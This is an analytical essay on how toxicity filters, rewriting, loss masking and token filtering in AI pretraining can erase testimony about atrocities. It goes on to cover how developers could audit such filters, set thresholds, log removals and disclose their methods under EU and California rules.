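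Labels could also describe a document's origin, which may help a model more than a toxicity rating. Common Corpus stores a licence for each text and, for most of them, a source address, but a model can learn from these fields only if the developer copies them into the training text. Luo and colleagues instead deleted ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes from the Harvard books, and the credits for shorthand writers from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The deletions made sense for a model of 1913, which should not be trained on later cataloguing, but they also removed evidence of who recorded the words and who has held the books since.

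### Rewriting

*Safety Pretraining* rewrites unsafe pages as well as tagging them. Llama 3.1 turned pages with low and medium harm scores into formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, producing over 100 billion tokens. It turned pages with the two highest scores into essays on ethics or dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. The aim was to keep the facts of events such as the Holocaust and add the context a reader needs.

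The paper's own example shows how much detail rewriting can remove. The original page is the caption of a postcard of the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. Two of the black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and the caption adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that racism once led people to do "very hurtful things". A model could learn from this that lynching was wrong, but the part of the conversation in the paper omits Duluth, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs.

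This results from the instructions as much as from any mistakes by Llama. The researchers wanted every sentence to be safe when read in isolation. Suppose the survivor wrote, "They called us insects and said none of us would see the morning." She condemns that threat, but in other sentences, so the rewriting model has to replace the line with something like "the attackers used dehumanising language". The new version keeps the subject but loses the survivor's own way of telling it and the words that might show what the killers intended. A small model may also introduce misunderstandings into an account that readers would take to be hers.

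The instructions in *Toxicity of the Commons* are more conservative. Llama must stay close to the original style and wording, list its changes, and return a passage untouched if it finds nothing toxic. But when a passage contains only hatred, Llama may rewrite all of it to express the opposite view. A newspaper column that defended lynching in 1895 could become one that condemned it in the same style. Unless the new column is labeled as a rewrite, it is a forged source, and a model trained on enough such forgeries would learn a false account of what newspapers printed at the time.

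Arnett and colleagues rewrite because out-of-copyright text is scarce. A developer who trains on web pages can discard doubtful ones and still have plenty. In *Safety Pretraining*, rewriting reduced attack success, and the finished models did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests. But losing one town's history would hardly change the scores on those tests. Rewriting is safest when the new version is an addition and the original is kept somewhere else.

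### Removing passages and hiding tokens

A filter can remove individual passages and keep the rest of a document. Dolma's developers did this at scale, cutting only the passages their classifiers had flagged from some documents and removing others entirely. This method keeps most of a long testimony but removes the killers' quoted words.

Finer methods work on single tokens. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token and is adjusted to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far off each prediction was. If a classifier flags the quoted words in the sentence "The commander shouted 'kill them all' and my brother fell", the developer can replace them with a blank marker, or leave them in place and set their loss to zero, which is known as loss masking. With loss masking, the model still processes the threat and learns to predict what came after it, but isn't trained to produce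 the threat itself.

Wang and colleagues write the total loss as

loss = −Σᵢ [ (1 − *l*ᵢ) log *p*ᵢ + *l*ᵢ *f*ᵢ ],

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, and *l*ᵢ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other. Masking sets *f*ᵢ to 0. A harsher version sets it to log(1 − *p*ᵢ), which penalises the model for expecting the flagged token at all.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter model near the end of its training. They mixed 212 million tokens from Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter into the last four billion training tokens. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and wrote significantly less toxic text. The model that never saw the posts wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it. The harsher version became slightly worse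 at predicting harmless Reddit posts, and Wang and colleagues found it more sensitive to wrongly flagged text. Masking therefore looks like the better choice for testimony, which classifiers often flag by mistake.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford compared filtering tokens with filtering whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. It also removed medical ability far more thoroughly. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The classifier that chose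 the tokens was small and needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train the model.

That thoroughness is a danger if the developer targets the wrong content. A token filter for "violence" could remove the killings from every testimony and leave only details such as the weather and village names. A filter for threats, slurs and incitement would do much less harm, but that content is harder to identify. Rathi and Radford did not test either filter.

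Personal names may be a better target. Courts have long published painful cases while hiding who was involved. Henderson and colleagues tried to learn this practice from decisions by the US Board of Immigration Appeals, some of which give the applicant's name and some only initials. They split the decisions into paragraphs, masked the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small model to predict whether the board had used a name or initials. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 80%. When they added a single sentence to unrelated biographies, the model became more likely to recommend initials if the sentence mentioned asylum or torture and less likely if it mentioned a crime, which is broadly what federal rules require.

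A filter like this could keep a torture survivor's account and remove her name. It would also follow one American agency's practice on naming people. German courts remove all identifying information from their judgments, while US federal courts name most parties, so a developer has to choose which practice the filter should learn. Loss masking might be a gentler way to withhold names. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on documents about invented people and things while discouraging them from producing the names. The models could still answer questions about those people and things. Nobody seems to have tried this with documents about real witnesses.

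### A collection to search but not to train on

The developer can also leave violent records out of training and keep them in a separate collection, which the model searches when someone asks a relevant question. Software splits the documents into short passages, indexes them, and adds the passages closest to the question to the prompt. At least in biology, models trained on filtered data can use information in the prompt almost as well as unfiltered models can.

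The Boston newspaper dataset shows what such a collection needs. For each article or advertisement, Cargnelutti and colleagues stored the people and places named, the subject, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lets software find text with a similar meaning. They transcribed everything twice, using two models, because the better one sometimes fills in damaged words with predicted text. It did this correctly in an advertisement for storage rooms, but an error in a witness statement could identify the wrong person as the shooter. The dataset also records where on the page each piece of text came from, so a reader can check it against the scan.

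Letting a model search an archive of filtered records does the most to respect survivors' consent, because the archive can delete a testimony as soon as the survivor withdraws it. The archive can also limit who may search the most sensitive records, and show a museum's explanation next to a propaganda leaflet. But the model has to identify when a search is needed and use the slang or slurs that would find the right document. Access to the archive also won't make it better at identifying propaganda in general. Chatbots already search the open web at enormous scale, but no developer seems to have announced a searchable collection of the historical records that its own filters removed.

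Another way to keep such material apart is to train a separate model on it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, with the period's prejudices left in. When the researchers prompted them with a period phrase for "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Such a model may be useful evidence of how people wrote, but not of what happened. The researchers argue that suppressing this output would make the models less valuable to historians. Instead, they published a content statement and terms of use, and they advise against any public chatbot without an output filter and a visible explanation.

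Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for ordinary models, with a filtered version for the public and a fuller one for trusted users. They think a developer could restore the missing material with fairly little extra training. In the biology experiments, however, a short course of extra training did not fully restore what the filter had removed, so it may take more training than they hope.

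### The three documents under each design

Suppose a museum has published the survivor's testimony, the killer's video is on social media with its gloating caption, and his supporters have posted the leaflet on their website. None of the experiments covered video, so the middle column below is an inference about the video's caption and any transcript.

| Design | Survivor's testimony | Killer's video | Leaflet |
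|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Kept, but filtered as usual if it were on her own blog | Filtered as usual; a listed archive's copy is kept | Filtered as usual; a listed archive's copy is kept with no warning |
| Separate topical class | Kept, unless the quoted threats mislead the classifier | Removed; a copy with an archive's explanation may stay | Removed |
| Tagging | Kept whole, perhaps with the same tag as the leaflet | Kept with a tag | Kept with a tag |
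| Rewriting | Outline kept; her words and the killers' words lost | Gloating replaced by a neutral or critical description | Turned into a lesson, a refusal or its own opposite |
| Removing passages | Kept without the killers' words | Almost nothing left | Almost nothing left |
| Loss masking | Read in full; the model does not practise the threats | Read, but teaches the model little | Read, but teaches the model little |
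| Separate collection | Searchable, and she can withdraw it | Searchable by permitted users | Searchable, with an explanation |

With loss masking, the model learns little from the leaflet, because it learns about flagged words by predicting the harmless words that follow them, and the leaflet has hardly any. The model would learn much more about the leaflet from a history book that quotes it at length.

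Most of the designs have a rough counterpart on the platforms:

| Design | Nearest platform exception | Largest use described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Facebook's former presumption that politicians' posts were newsworthy | Historical research models, tens of billions of tokens |
| Separate topical class | YouTube's exception for documentary and educational videos | Experiments on a few million web pages |
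| Tagging | Warning screens | Part of the data for PaLM 2 |
| Rewriting | A narrated or re-edited version of the footage | 100 billion tokens, for a small research model |
| Removing passages | Blurring part of the picture | Dolma, an open training collection |
| Hiding or masking tokens | Blurring part of the picture | Experiments with up to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Separate collection | Preservation out of public view | General web search; no dedicated collection known |

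The comparison is weakest for rewriting. A YouTube uploader adds the narration, knows what the footage shows and can keep the original, whereas a rewriting model has only the page. Viewers can see a warning screen, but a user who asks a chatbot about the massacre may never learn that a tag shaped the answer.

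## How can a developer, or an outsider, tell whether an exception works?

An exception works if it keeps the documents that the rule protects without letting through much of what the filter exists to remove. A developer can measure both effects by running the filter twice on the same labelled documents, first without the exception and then with it. For 457 testimonies and 457 pieces of propaganda, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

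| | Without the exception | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonies removed | 64 (14%) | 23 (5%) |
| Propaganda removed | 411 (90%) | 393 (86%) |

The exception keeps 41 more testimonies and 18 more pieces of propaganda. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from losing a testimony compared with admitting a piece of propaganda. No developer seems to have published such a comparison for records of atrocities.

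### The audit in order

The developer starts by writing a rule for what the filter must keep, clear enough that two people applying it separately would usually agree. The rule might read, "Keep any document that reports, records or analyses violence, including one that quotes threats or slurs, unless its author endorses them." A developer who writes the rule after seeing the results may be tempted to decide that whatever the filter removed should have been removed.

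Next, the auditor assembles a test set of testimony, court records, reporting, denial and propaganda. Denial needs its own category because it is often calm and footnoted, so a toxicity filter may pass it while removing a survivor's angry account of the same event. The auditor should draw the documents from archives or an unfiltered crawl, because the finished training collection no longer contains the documents the filter wrongly removed.

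People who know the conflict and its languages then label each document without seeing the filter's score. General expertise isn't always enough, since the specialist in extremist speech who checked 30 texts from Dolma could not classify four of them. Stranisci and colleagues also recommend consulting members of the groups that the documents describe. Two people should label each document independently, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed. If they disagree about 15% of the documents, a false-removal rate of 5% could be due largely to the labels rather than the filter. Calculating the rate with and without the disputed documents would show how much they affect it.

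The auditor then runs the whole pipeline in its real order and notes which step removed each document. Testing only the toxicity filter could make an exception appear to work even if a quality filter later drops the same pages.

Finally, the auditor reports false removals and missed harm for each language, conflict and type of source, because an average can hide a serious failure. If a filter wrongly removes 2% of 900 English testimonies and 32% of 100 Arabic ones, its overall rate is 5%. The auditor also needs both figures for each group. The toxicity filter described in *Apertus* covers Chinese, English and seven other European languages, but not Arabic, Ukrainian or Khmer. It would wrongly remove no Arabic documents, but it would also miss all the Arabic propaganda.

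### Why a small sample misleads

Suppose the auditor expects a false-removal rate of about 5% and wants to know it to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of documents is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456.2, so the auditor needs 457 documents that the filter should keep. Halving the margin to 1 point would take about four times as many.

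With only 50 documents, a filter that removes 5% of testimony has an 8% chance of removing none of them and appearing to make no errors. If it removes two, the true rate probably lies between about 1% and 14%. Stranisci and colleagues set 50 as the minimum for each world region in their audit. That is enough to reveal very large differences, but not to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 8%.

The auditor needs 457 documents for each group in the report. Three types of source to keep, three languages and four conflicts make 36 combinations, which would take 16,452 documents. If two people spent ten minutes each on every document, labelling would take nearly 5,500 hours. Reporting results by language, by conflict and by source type, rather than for every combination, takes far fewer documents because each one counts towards all three. If the documents were evenly spread, 1,828 would be enough,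 and labelling them would take about 600 hours. But the auditor could then miss a problem that affects only, say, Khmer testimony.

Measuring how much harm a filter misses usually takes more documents, because rates closer to 50% are harder to estimate precisely. If the filter misses about 15% of propaganda, measuring that rate to within 2 percentage points takes 1,225 pieces of propaganda.

The formula also assumes that the documents are independent and randomly sampled. If 457 statements come from one archive and share a template, the filter may treat them all alike, and the auditor learns much less than from 457 independent documents. Some massacres have left fewer than 457 documents, so the auditor can test every one and report exactly how many the filter removed.

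### Choosing a threshold

The developer can compare several thresholds after scoring the test set once. Suppose it contains 900 pages to keep and 100 to remove, close to the ratio of topical to toxic pages about hate and violence in C4. The last three columns add up the errors, counting each missed harmful page as one, five or ten wrongly removed pages:

| Threshold | Wrongly removed | Harmful pages missed | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Counts 5 | Counts 10 |
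|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 180 | 10 | 190 | 230 | **280** |
| 0.6 | 45 | 30 | 75 | **195** | 345 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 60 | **69** | 309 | 609 |

The best threshold depends on how the developer weighs the two kinds of error. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 catches 20 more harmful pages but removes another 135 legitimate ones, almost seven for each harmful page caught. The developer has to decide whether one more page of propaganda in the training data would do as much damage as losing seven legitimate pages.

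If a score were the true probability that a page is harmful, the developer could calculate the threshold directly as

*c*ᵣ / (*c*ᵣ + *c*ₘ),

where *c*ᵣ is the cost of a wrongful removal and *c*ₘ the cost of a miss. With a miss five times as costly, the filter should remove any page with more than a one in six chance of being harmful. Toxicity scores often aren't reliable probabilities, so a table based on labelled documents is safer.

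The harm done by a wrongful removal also depends on how many other pages describe the same event. A developer may give this harm too little weight, because a company gets blamed when its model produces hateful text, but hardly anyone notices missing testimony. If the developer published the weight it gives to each kind of error, historians and archives could challenge its choices. The developer should also choose the threshold using one half of the labelled documents and report errors on the other half, since a threshold chosen to suit one set will look better on that set than elsewhere.

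### A log of removals

To reverse a removal, the developer has to be able to find the document again and know why the filter removed it. A log entry for the survivor's testimony from the imaginary massacre might contain:

| Record | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | Web address and date of the crawl | Finding the original copy |
| Hash | 5b7e… | Checking whether the page has changed |
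| Filter version | Toxicity filter 2.3 | Finding everything that a faulty version removed |
| Score and threshold | 0.64, with removal at 0.60 | Restoring pages after a change of threshold |
| Reason | Quoted threat in paragraph 14; no exception applied | Checking the decision by hand |

If the developer later raises the threshold to 0.70, a search of the log will find this page and every other page to restore before the next training run. At about 200 bytes per entry, a log of a billion removals would take up 200 gigabytes, which is small compared with the hundreds of terabytes of text that the Apertus developers processed.

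In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. He adds that developers' documentation tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story afterwards. Software that logs each removal as it happens avoids some of this. But the log doesn't record why people chose 0.60, so the developer also needs a dated note explaining that decision.

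Publishing the entire log would create a directory of propaganda and help propagandists learn how to get past the filter. Letting each archive search the log for its own addresses would be safer.

### How an archive could contest an exclusion

If an archive's pages are missing from a model's training data, the archive first has to find out whether a filter removed them, because its own website may have kept them out. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Apertus developers checked these files in January 2025 for the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text, and applied any blocks to material collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. According to the Swiss National AI Institute, blocking even one common AI crawler counted as opting out. A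 museum that blocked a single company's crawler in 2024 may therefore have had more than a decade of its pages removed from the training data.

Robots.txt lets a site's owner keep pages out of training data, but there seems to be no standard way for owners to ask that a filter keep pages in. The other channels for enquiries and complaints also mainly serve people who want their work left out. The European Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used protected content from a particular website. The answer would be of limited use to an archive, since "yes" could mean that only one page in a thousand survived the filter, and "no" would not explain what had removed the pages. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page offers a form for customers who want model documentation and for complaints under the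 copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, but neither purpose covers an archive whose pages a filter wrongly removed.

A removal log could make the process fairly simple. The archive would send the developer a list of addresses and hashes, with a note on where the documents came from. The developer would look them up in the log and have someone read a sample. It would then restore what the rule protects, and correct the filter if the errors followed a pattern. One request should be able to cover a whole collection, so the archive doesn't have to argue for each page.

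Experience with platforms suggests that even this would burden archives heavily. Most of the removals that Facebook reversed in early 2020 had not been appealed, and the users who posted the two videos from Iran got them back only after the Oversight Board raised their cases. Those users at least knew what they had lost, whereas an archive would have to search the developer's log to find out. A large museum could assign someone to do that, but a survivors' association with one volunteer probably could not. Developers therefore need to look for mistakes themselves, by regularly reading a random sample of what their filters removed.

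### What EU rules make developers disclose

The European Commission's template for public summaries covers filtering mainly in its section on removing illegal content. Developers must describe in general terms the measures they use, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers, but don't have to reveal business details. The section excludes data selection, for example to make a model more capable, so it doesn't cover quality filters and arguably doesn't cover a toxicity filter aimed at lawful text.

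Elsewhere in the template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and, if they used only part of one, describe in general terms how they chose that part. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small archive would rarely appear on this list even if the developer had used all its pages. Developers do not have to give thresholds, error rates or the number of documents removed. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but does not check whether particular works were in the training data. For models released before 2 August 2025, the summary isn't due until August 2027.

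The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes commitments to respect opt-outs from text and data mining, which help owners who want their pages left out. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that xAI signed the code's security chapter but not its transparency chapter. They expect developers to meet most of the AI Act's requirements through confidential documents, which would leave the public summary of training content as one of the few documents an outsider can read.

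California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to cover data cleaning and filtering in general, but only in a high-level summary. Orr describes the early disclosures as vague.

### Could an outsider run the audit?

For most of the first year, outsiders had almost no summaries to examine. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that there were still no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. By the time enforcement began in August, there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None named the specific websites the developer had crawled, and most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the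 version. Without the version, an outsider can't reconstruct what went into the filter.

The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and for Apertus 1.5 show how much disclosure varies:

| What the audit needs | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The text before filtering | Common Crawl, no version; other sources in general terms | Named datasets with links |
| The filter | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | Type of classifier, its training data and a link to code |
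| The threshold | Not given | Not in the summary, but the paper on the first version gives 5% per language |
| Error rates by group | Not given | Not given |

An outsider could not run the audit on GPT-6 Astra's filters, because the words "may include" leave it unclear whether OpenAI used any particular measure. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) marks down the same wording in an earlier OpenAI summary, but still gives that summary's data-processing section 90% for transparency. The grades mostly measure how well a developer has answered the template's questions, so even a perfect score would not mean anyone could test the filter.

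An outsider could do much of this audit on Apertus, starting with its toxicity classifiers. They were trained partly on the data behind *Toxicity of the Commons*, in which Llama was oversensitive to descriptions of violence. Apertus may have inherited that problem, and running the classifiers on labelled testimony would test this. The 5% cut-off depends on the scores of all the other documents in the same language, but a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate it to within about half a percentage point. By July 2026, the Swiss developers had published the code that prepared the text for the first version and promised the code for version 1.5.

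Companies could allow a sealed test of their filters without revealing the classifier or its threshold. An outside group would label documents that the developer had never seen. The developer would run them through its pipeline and return only the decision on each document and the step that made it. The group would need proof that this was the pipeline used in training, perhaps a software hash that the developer had deposited beforehand. The company could publish the results in the EU template, which already has an optional box for other information about data processing. OpenAI entered "N/A" in that box in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.
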